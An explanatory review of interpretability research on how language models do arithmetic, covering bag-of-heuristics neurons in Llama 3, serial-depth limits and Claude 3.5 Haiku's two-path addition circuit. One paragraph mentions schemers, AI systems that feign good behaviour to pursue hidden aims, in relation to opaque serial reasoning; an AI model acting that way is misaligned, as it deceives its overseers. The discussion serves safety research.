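# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of arithmetic and reasoning in language models

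## What separates a heuristic from an algorithm in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It isn't programmed to add or subtract. It learns whatever arithmetic it can do from text during training, and its developers don't know in advance what method it will learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such methods by examining a network's internal activity and interfering with it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the four models they examined solve short arithmetic problems using a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general procedure or recalling stored answers.

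A heuristic here is a simple rule that holds for some inputs and narrows down the possible answers or favours some of them, such as "if both numbers are even, favour even results". In a bag of heuristics, many such rules add their contributions in no particular order, and the correct answer ends up with the highest total. An algorithm is a procedure that gives the correct answer for every input in its domain. Other researchers studying the same kind of calculation have found structured, exact methods. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean.

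### From "226 - 68 =" to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues use the prompt "226 - 68 =" as their running example. Llama 3 8B, one of the models they studied, splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Its vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model therefore never receives 2, 2 and 6 as separate digits, and it would have to recover them before it could subtract column by column. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time may well work differently.

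What follows is a forward pass, one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which serves as the running state at that token's position (the technical name is the residual stream). The network then applies its layers in order, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and both add something to the running state instead of replacing it. If h is the state that enters a layer, then

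h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these two lines across the whole network. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the state at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that the blocks have written so far. This is what makes a bag of heuristics possible in the first place, because hundreds of components can each push the same total a little without any of them coordinating the rest.

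Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the local state. The model has to produce its answer at the equals sign, and only attention can move information about 226 and 68 there. In Llama 3 8B, only a few heads matter for this, and each copies from a single position.

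The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons measures how well the running state matches a pattern and adds a fixed vector to the state in proportion to the match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading, with the pattern as a "key" and the added vector as a "value" that represents the tokens likely to come next. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the number tokens in that range more likely.

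After the last layer, the model converts the state at the equals sign into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. If 158 has the highest logit, the model outputs 158. The neuron for 150 to 180 raises the logit for 158 relative to the logit for 300 but does little to separate 158 from 157, so other neurons have to distinguish those two.

### Why one pass allows only so many steps in a row

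All the neurons in a layer work at once, on a state that earlier blocks have produced. A step that needs the result of another step must therefore come later in the stack. The number of steps a calculation must do in sequence is its serial depth. The number of layers limits the serial depth a network can handle in a single pass, however wide the network is.

Counting layers is a crude measure of serial depth because layers can contain different amounts of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a more precise measure from complexity theory. It represents the network as a graph of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and counts the steps in the longest path from input to output. For Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length, this gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest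 version measured and 11,662 for the largest.

Those figures sound generous, but most of the steps go into adding up long lists of numbers inside matrix multiplications. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, a state of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

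Doubling the width d adds only four steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among models with published weights that reason in writing, none of those examined was deeper than 17,000 steps, and depth has grown little in recent years.

A model can get around the limit set by its fixed number of layers by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to another forward pass, so the first layer can use a result from the top layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute only what very shallow logic circuits can compute if it must answer at once. If it can write T steps first, and its state grows slowly with the length of the input,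 it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that the steps add little power if their number grows logarithmically with the length of the input, but add significant power on sequential problems if it grows linearly.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, where only the remainder of a sum counts, is easy to compute in parallel, and one layer was enough for its simplest case. Nobody knows a shallow parallel method for the other three tasks, which were composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit. On these, models that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a handful of layers, while models that did not write out steps either needed great depth or failed.

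The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without limit, not what training will find for a pair of three-digit numbers. In principle, 32 layers are more than enough to borrow across three columns. So if a model answers "226 - 68 =" with a bag of heuristics, lack of depth is a poor explanation, and something else about training must favour heuristics.

This ceiling on depth is also specific to the standard transformer design. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A model that feeds its internal state back in place of written tokens could raise the ceiling far more. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

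### What experiments on a model's insides can prove

Most of the evidence about how models calculate comes from three kinds of experiment. One is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded each component's activity. They then ran it on "226 - 68 =", replaced one component's activity with the recorded version, and checked whether the probability of 158, the correct answer, fell and that of 38, the answer to the first prompt, rose. A large change means the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts.

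Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting activations from a different run into a correct run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting activations from the correct run into the other run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, so the test for necessity misses both. If the answer needs both, restoring one changes nothing, so the test for sufficiency misses both. Because a bag of heuristics has many overlapping contributions, the effect of any one neuron seems likely to understate what the group does. The result also holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) documents cases where a different measure of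 success, or a different way of corrupting the prompt, led to a different interpretation.

Ablation is a blunter test, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the model depended on the component, but the researcher still doesn't know what for. The component may have held the number 68, or only the information that the text is arithmetic. If the answers don't get worse, that is even weaker evidence, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which this compensation offset about 70 percent of the loss. Researchers also average out everything except a proposed circuit, the subset of components that they think carries out the task. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is sufficient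 for those prompts, but the test doesn't show how the circuit works.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activity without changing the model. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the right result out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards, so the answer appears about halfway through the network.

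The model may not use the information a probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, since a probe reveals only a correlation. In an experiment from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise, irrelevant to the network's task. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To check for this, researchers retrain it on randomised labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and the better it learns them, the more they discount its original accuracy. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be encoded in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates this with sentence structure, which a non-linear probe recovered more accurately.

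### Three questions about one sum

Whether to call a method found in these experiments a "heuristic" or an "algorithm" is a matter of interpretation. It depends on three questions that discussions often conflate: whether the method is exact or approximate, whether it runs in series or in parallel, and whether it needs few stored rules or many. The sum 36 + 59 is enough to show that these questions are separate.

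The addition method taught in school starts with the rightmost column. To add 36 and 59, we add 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The method is exact for numbers of any length and needs only the hundred sums of two digits and a rule for carrying. It is also serial, because in the worst case no column can be finished before the one to its right.

Computer hardware often adds differently. A carry-lookahead adder works out for every column at once whether it will produce a carry by itself and whether it would pass along one it received. Here the units column will produce a carry because 6 + 9 exceeds 9. The tens column will not send a carry even if it receives one, because 3 + 5 is only 8. (If its digits added up to 9, it would pass an incoming carry along.) The adder then combines these results in groups, and groups of groups, instead of passing a carry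 from column to column. This is no faster with two columns, but for 16-digit binary numbers a standard design takes 8 units of delay where the column-by-column method takes 31. Carry-lookahead is as exact as the schoolbook method and uses similar rules, but it would not count as an algorithm if the word meant "one step after another".

A complete table of answers is also exact, and looking up an answer takes only one step. But the table needs 10,000 entries to cover pairs of numbers up to 99 and a million to cover pairs up to 999, and it has no answers for larger numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to exclude giant tables from their measure of depth because a large enough table can replace long serial reasoning for any function.

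Finally, rounding turns the sum into 40 + 60 = 100. This is quick and needs very few rules, but the answer is off by 5.

| Method | Result for 36 + 59 | Exact? | Steps in a row | Stored rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook carrying | 95 | Yes, at any length | One per column | About a hundred |
| Carry-lookahead | 95 | Yes, at any length | Grows slowly with length | About a hundred, plus rules for combining carries |
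| Full answer table | 95 | Yes, within its range | One | 10,000 for numbers up to 99 |
| Rounding | 100 | No | Two | A few |

A method can give exact answers even if none of its parts does so alone. For example, two rules are enough to compute 36 + 59. The first rounds the second number to the nearest ten, which gives 36 + 60 = 96. Since any whole number from 55 to 64 rounds to 60, the true sum must be between 91 and 100. The second rule adds the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Only 95 satisfies both rules, and the same two rules work for any pair of two-digit numbers. Showing that each of a model's components is rough therefore does not show that the model lacks an algorithm. Its errors, and its behaviour on sums it is unlikely to have seen in training, are better evidence.

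A researcher can describe any behaviour on a limited range as a bag of heuristics by using enough narrow rules, down to one per sum, but such a description explains nothing. The description becomes informative when the researcher can name the rules, compare their number with the number of sums they cover, and predict where they will fail.

According to one argument in AI safety, training disfavours schemers, AI systems that feign good behaviour to pursue their own aims, because they must do extra hidden reasoning before each action. The relevant question for this argument is whether a model computes serially or in parallel. The argument would gain some support from cases where models use a parallel method even though a serial one would work, but not from cases where they merely approximate or memorise.

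## Three-digit arithmetic in Llama 3: neurons that each respond to a number pattern

The evidence that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics comes mostly from Llama 3 8B and problems like "226 - 68 =". Nikankin and colleagues combined two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operations, gave the model no worked examples, and kept only problems whose answer is a single token. Division drops the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama 3 8B gets 97 percent of the additions right, 96 percent of the subtractions, 92 percent of the divisions and 84 percent of the multiplications.

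They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, which does better on multiplication and worse on division, and on two older models that are bad at arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B gets 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23 and 9 percent. Their division scores are higher, at 75 and 64 percent, but half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0.

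### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, with a score that combines the two effects one would hope to see. Let P be the probability of an answer before the swap and P* its probability afterwards. For 158, the correct answer, and 38, the answer to the other prompt, a component scores

E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

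Suppose a swap halves the probability of 158, from 0.90 to 0.45, and triples that of 38, from 0.001 to 0.003. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the component's score is 1.5. Both terms are relative changes, so a component can have a high score even if 38 remains very unlikely.

The circuit found by this search contains all of the MLPs and very few attention heads. Every operation uses the same three heads. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Including these, addition, subtraction and division each use six heads, and multiplication uses 20. The first MLP has a different role and acts at the positions of the numbers. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. So although the model receives 68 as a single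 token, information about its last digit is available after the first layer.

To check the circuit, they replaced the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled this ratio so that 0 stands for a model with every component averaged out and 1 for the intact model. The resulting score, which they call faithfulness, averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. These scores are high, but they don't measure how often the circuit answers correctly. If the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 19.2 and 157 had one of 20, the ratio would be 0.96 but the model would answer 157.

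The linear probe could read the answer only from layer 16 onwards, so the calculation presumably happens in the MLPs from that layer on. Other work roughly agrees. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also puts the boundary near layer 16, after which three-digit addition depends almost entirely on the last token and the model can largely do without attention. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy passed 50 percent only at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29, so the answer seems to build up over many layers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the correct result of larger additions emerged in GPT-NeoX-20B only around layers 35 to 40 of 44.

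Nikankin and colleagues then applied the same patching score to individual neurons in these later MLPs. Very few neurons had a large effect. The circuit still had high faithfulness when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5 percent of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operation. The sets for any two operations overlap by only 54 percent on average, so they analyzed a separate circuit for each operation.

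There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and the model handles them all with 3,200 neurons. It therefore can't have a separate neuron for each pair, which is the simplest reason to reject pure memorisation.

### What a single neuron responds to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity over a grid of all pairs of numbers to find the pattern that activates it (its key). They interpreted the vector that the neuron adds (its value) with the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final state and computes which tokens it would make more likely.

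Many of the grids have a shape that a person can describe. Some neurons, called direct heuristics, depend on both numbers and favour tokens that are correct answers for the pairs that activate them. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is one example. Other neurons, called indirect heuristics, depend on only one of the numbers and presumably supply information to neurons in later layers. For instance, a neuron in layer 16 is active in multiplications when the second number is below 100 and ends in 1, but the tokens it favours most, such as 844, 848 and 873, have no obvious connection to that pattern.

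By looking through the grids, they arrived at five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | Addition: results from 240 to 270. Top tokens include 254, 255 and 253 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a given remainder | Subtraction: results divisible by 8. Top tokens include 192, 384 and 288 |
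| Digit pattern | a number or the result fits a three-digit template | Addition: results with 6 in the tens place. Top tokens include 164, 163 and 464 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | Subtraction: the top token is 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | Division only: results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

An algorithm then assigned the labels. For example, 4,216 subtractions in this range of numbers satisfy the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the algorithm finds the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron contributes most to the correct answer, and assigns the label if at least 60 percent of them satisfy the rule. For an indirect heuristic, the algorithm uses the neuron's activity alone, because such a neuron isn't expected to favour the right answer. A neuron can get several labels, and 91 percent of the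 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one.

The significance of passing the 0.6 threshold depends on the rule. The 4,216 subtractions are about 9 percent of all possible subtractions, so a neuron with random activity would score about 0.09, and 0.6 is a high threshold. But about half of all problems satisfy "the first number is even", so a random neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule. Nikankin and colleagues chose 0.6 by manually estimating the number of wrong labels. Even a correct label may be too broad. For example, the ten tokens that the "divisible by 8" neuron promotes most are all divisible by 16.

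### How rough rules can single out 158

An example with three such neurons shows how they could produce an answer. The first is the neuron for results from 150 to 180. Suppose a second responds to results from 130 to 160 and a third to results that end in 8, and that each adds exactly 1 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
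|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two ranges overlap from 150 to 160, and 158 is the only number there that ends in 8. The schoolbook method has to borrow because 8 is larger than 6, but no step here corresponds to borrowing. The ranges depend only on the rough size of the result, and the third rule depends only on the last digits.

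The real contributions vary in size and are far more numerous, which makes the method tolerant of faults. If the "ends in 8" neuron contributed only half as much, 158 would still have the highest total, by 2.5 to 2. Without the 130-to-160 neuron, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and contributions from other neurons would have to break the tie.

"Unordered" describes only the final addition. Attention has to deliver the two numbers before any neuron can respond to their difference, and an indirect heuristic is useful only if a later layer uses its output. The calculation therefore runs in a few sequential stages, with much parallel work inside the later ones.

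### Removing the neurons, and the problems the model gets wrong

If this account is right, removing the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy more on problems that satisfy the rule than on problems that don't. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems of each kind, all of which the model had answered correctly, and set the activity of the neurons labeled with that rule to zero. On the problems that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent. For most rules, though not all, it fell less on the other problems.

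So most answers stayed correct when a whole group of neurons was removed, for two reasons. Some neurons stay inactive on many problems that satisfy their rule (poor recall), so removing them had little effect on those problems. Several unrelated rules also support each answer, as in the table above.

A second experiment removed a different set of neurons for each problem. For "226 - 68 =", these were the neurons that best fit the rules satisfied by the problem's numbers and its result. In all four models, this hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules the problem does not satisfy. This is the best evidence for the account, because the neurons' labels alone were enough to predict which neurons a given answer depends on.

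The labels were much less useful for explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that too few neurons cover them. The matching neurons did add less to the correct answer on average in the failed problems, but the difference was slight. Neither test shows whether the mistakes occur where a bag of rules would produce them, for instance near the edges of ranges.

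### Heuristics during training

A model could learn a proper procedure first and later replace it with heuristics, or the reverse. To see whether either happened in Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues used the public copies of the model saved throughout its training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well by Pythia's standards, to the final one at step 143,000.

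The heuristic neurons in the finished model acquired their labels gradually during training. At each checkpoint, the ones that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total contribution from heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the second removal experiment at each checkpoint, using problems that the checkpoint got right. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing random heuristic neurons did far less damage. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

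This is reasonable evidence about Pythia, but Pythia gets 4 percent of subtractions right, so it would be odd to find a robust procedure in it at any stage. The result is weak evidence about how Llama 3 8B came to get 96 percent right.

### Does this rule out an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of rule and may have imposed their own concepts on the model. Their caution about models that read one digit at a time may also reflect a fundamental difference. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the way the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether circular representations of numbers reliably emerge. They do when an answer spans several tokens, because the model has to compute each part as a remainder. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the outcome varies at random with the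 optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.

*Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same 0.6 rule to the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, but used narrower categories, based on which digit the result has in the ones, tens or hundreds place. Only 66 of the 320 neurons got a label, so the 91 percent figure depends partly on how many kinds of rule were available. One reply to the forum post *maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* proposed limits that would make such descriptions easier to test, such as requiring each heuristic to depend directly on fewer than five others, but the neuron labels contain no information about these dependencies.

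The restriction to problems that the model answers correctly removes only 3 percent of Llama 3 8B's addition problems, but 96 percent of Pythia's subtraction problems.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the rules describe the result. Among the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues labelled on symbolic problems, 1,813 labels concern the result and 491 concern the two numbers in the problem. If a neuron is active whenever the result ends in 8, then that neuron or something before it must already have combined the last digits of the two numbers. The result's rough size is easy to compute as a weighted difference of two magnitudes, but its last digit wraps around at ten and needs a more complicated calculation. The labels record which problems activate a neuron but not how the earlier layers make it so selective, so those layers could be using an exact method.

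Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, which they describe in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Layer 18 has 28 neurons that fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's position in a cycle of a fixed length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron for even results would count as a modulo heuristic in the table above, but here it belongs to the cluster for 2. Together, the cycles can determine a digit exactly. For example, an even result that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a similar account of addition as rotation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. However, Feucht and colleagues had to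 amplify the cyclic features tenfold to steer the output, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) challenge this account more directly in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity distinguishes the sub-problems in one digit place, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. Then they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles only units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as predicted in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. They also plotted the strongest neurons in each group and found familiar heuristics, such as a neuron in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to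 results from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of a digit-by-digit method.

That is plausible, but the comparison of rules and groups is small and qualitative. About 60 percent of the neurons in an average layer also belong to one of the groups, far more than 1.5 percent. The main experiments left out every sum with a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues inserted the units group's activity from 347 + 415, which has a carry. The answer mostly changed to 572, not 582, so the units group supplied the new digit without the carry.

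The schoolbook method differs from three separate digit sums because it carries, but researchers have had little success finding a carry inside language models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether they can locate a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and raises the possibility that the models have none. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99 percent of such problems, yet *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that methods which search the internal state by rotating its axes cannot match any part of it to a carry. These methods could miss a carry in some other form. Range rules would make a separate carry unnecessary, because the rough size of the result already includes the carry's effect.

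On balance, the experiments support the claim that many neurons with rough, overlapping preferences produce the answer together, but not the stronger claim that no exact method organises those neurons. This disagreement matters less for the question of serial depth, because range rules, cycles and digit groups all work in parallel, and none of these studies found the model going through the columns one at a time.

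### Changing one digit of the answer

Removing neurons can show that a model needs them. Someone who understands what the neurons do should also be able to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, and Du and colleagues tried this with their 320 addition neurons. Setting all 320 to zero cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 92.0 to 0.3 percent, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference.

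They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activity of the 320 neurons. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, and its weights show which neurons matter most for each digit. To turn a result that ends in 6 into one that ends in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. Such changes worked in 81.4 percent of cases for the ones place and 68.1 percent for the tens. For the hundreds place, they used 100 neurons but succeeded in only 39 percent of cases.

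Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2 percent of the time and changing it to a 9 worked 93.4 percent of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9 percent of the time. Digits arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0, would explain this pattern better than separate yes-or-no rules for each digit, which give no reason for it. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the rotation account.

The method also corrected 213 of 388 sums that the model had gotten wrong. The experimenter must already know the right digit, so this tests the neurons' role and isn't a way to improve the model. Control over the model's answers is also weaker in other cases. It is about 61 percent for the last digit of subtractions, even with 150 neurons, and 49 and 42 percent for additions in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 70B, respectively.

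### The same neurons in word problems and code

A collection of narrow rules might depend on the form in which problems usually appear. Naganna and colleagues tested this by writing each calculation in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. The form makes a large difference to accuracy, with Llama 3 8B getting 75 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 percent in code and 65 percent in words.

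The neurons, however, are largely the same. Naganna and colleagues ranked them by importance separately for each form and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest with lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank with longer ones, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. For addition and subtraction, lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer yielded enough shared neurons to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing random neurons barely changed it.

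They then took calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80 to 85 percent in multiplication and about 90 percent in division when the successful run was a word problem, but the results were less consistent when it was code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

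Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment fits that conclusion, but copying the neurons' activity from the successful run partly copies the answer, because that run had already arrived at the right answer and these neurons write it from layer 16 onwards. The repair shows that the route from these neurons to the output still works in the failed run, but it doesn't explain why their activity was wrong. The cause may lie in earlier layers that have to extract the numbers and the operation from a sentence.

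Only 31 percent of the shared neurons fell into the same families of rules in all three forms, with a high of 54 percent for addition and a low of 20 percent for multiplication. Partial overlap was much higher and well above chance, so the neurons keep roughly the same role, but a label such as "results that end in 8" or "results from 150 to 180" is at best an approximate description of what a neuron does.

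## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku: lookup tables and parallel paths

The labels on Llama's neurons describe which sums activate them, but not how earlier neurons feed later ones. Anthropic traced such connections in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It described the work in two companion papers from March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method and the main experiments on addition, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) shows where else the model uses the same components. The researchers found that the model estimates the size of the sum on one path, works out its last digit on another, and then combines the two.

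### A replacement model with 30 million features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its contribution hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with "features", artificial units that are easier to interpret because very few of them are active at once. A network that predicts an MLP's output from its input in this way is a transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the running state at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the state at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) is the activity of the features there, then

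a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output, E and D are matrices that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output and penalizes active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 are active per token.

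The replacement model, which uses these features in place of the MLPs, is fairly inaccurate. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add back the missing part of every MLP output as an "error node" and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

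They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of an arrow between two nodes is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An algorithm removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

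Researchers can test a feature on every addition problem in a range, which isn't possible for most tasks. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid. In these operand plots, features that depend on one of the numbers appear as horizontal or vertical stripes, and features that depend on the sum appear as diagonals. Features for a particular combination of inputs appear as isolated points, which repeat at regular intervals if only the last digits matter. The plots also exposed labeling errors. Working only from examples of ordinary text, the researchers had mislabeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5".

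### From 36 + 59 to 95

In the labels below, an underscore stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately".

| Stage | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the inputs | ~30, ~59 | _6, _9 |
| Number to add | add ~57 | add _9 |
| Lookup | ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 |
| Property of the sum | sum ~92 | sum ends in 5 |

Both paths then feed a feature for sums that end in 95, and together they produce the output 95. The labels 57, 59 and 60 all refer to 59, because each rough feature covers a range and its label marks only the approximate center. The graph also contains coarser versions of the rough path, with features such as "~40 + ~50".

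Neither path is enough by itself. Of the possible sums from 0 to 198, 20 end in 5, and if "sum ~92" covers 88 to 97, the rough path leaves ten candidates. Only 95 is on both lists. Combining the paths works as long as the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, but an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 and put the answer off by exactly ten. Haiku made no errors on the 10,000 sums in the test, so its rough path must be precise enough for this range. For three-digit sums, the estimate would need about ten times the relative precision, or some other path would have to supply the tens digit. Lindsey and colleagues list longer problems as an open question.

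The middle stage, where the model combines properties of the two inputs, uses what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. They also give a reason why the model needs such a stage. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If the two numbers contribute separately, then

input(6, 9) + input(7, 8) = input(6, 8) + input(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "ends in 5" should be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, so both terms on the left exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum that ends in 4 or 6. A feature for "_6 + _9" avoids this problem. It can receive 1 from a final 6 in the first number, 1 from a final 9 in the second, and have a threshold of 1.5. The "ends in 5" feature can then collect the output of ten such lookups,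 one for each suitable pair of last digits.

These lookups need little memorization because there are only a hundred pairs of last digits. The rough path makes a separate carry unnecessary, as the range rules do in Llama 3, and no group of features in the simplified graph represents a carry.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts this method with two simpler possibilities, a huge memorized table of sums and the schoolbook algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics", by analogy with the bag of heuristics. That name fits the rough path better than the last-digit path, because the last-digit path is exact. Together, the two paths give exact sums over the whole range tested.

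### Suppressing one path at a time

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions about Haiku need a separate test. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group's activity in Haiku itself and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. Reversing the sign suppresses the group more strongly than setting its activity to zero.

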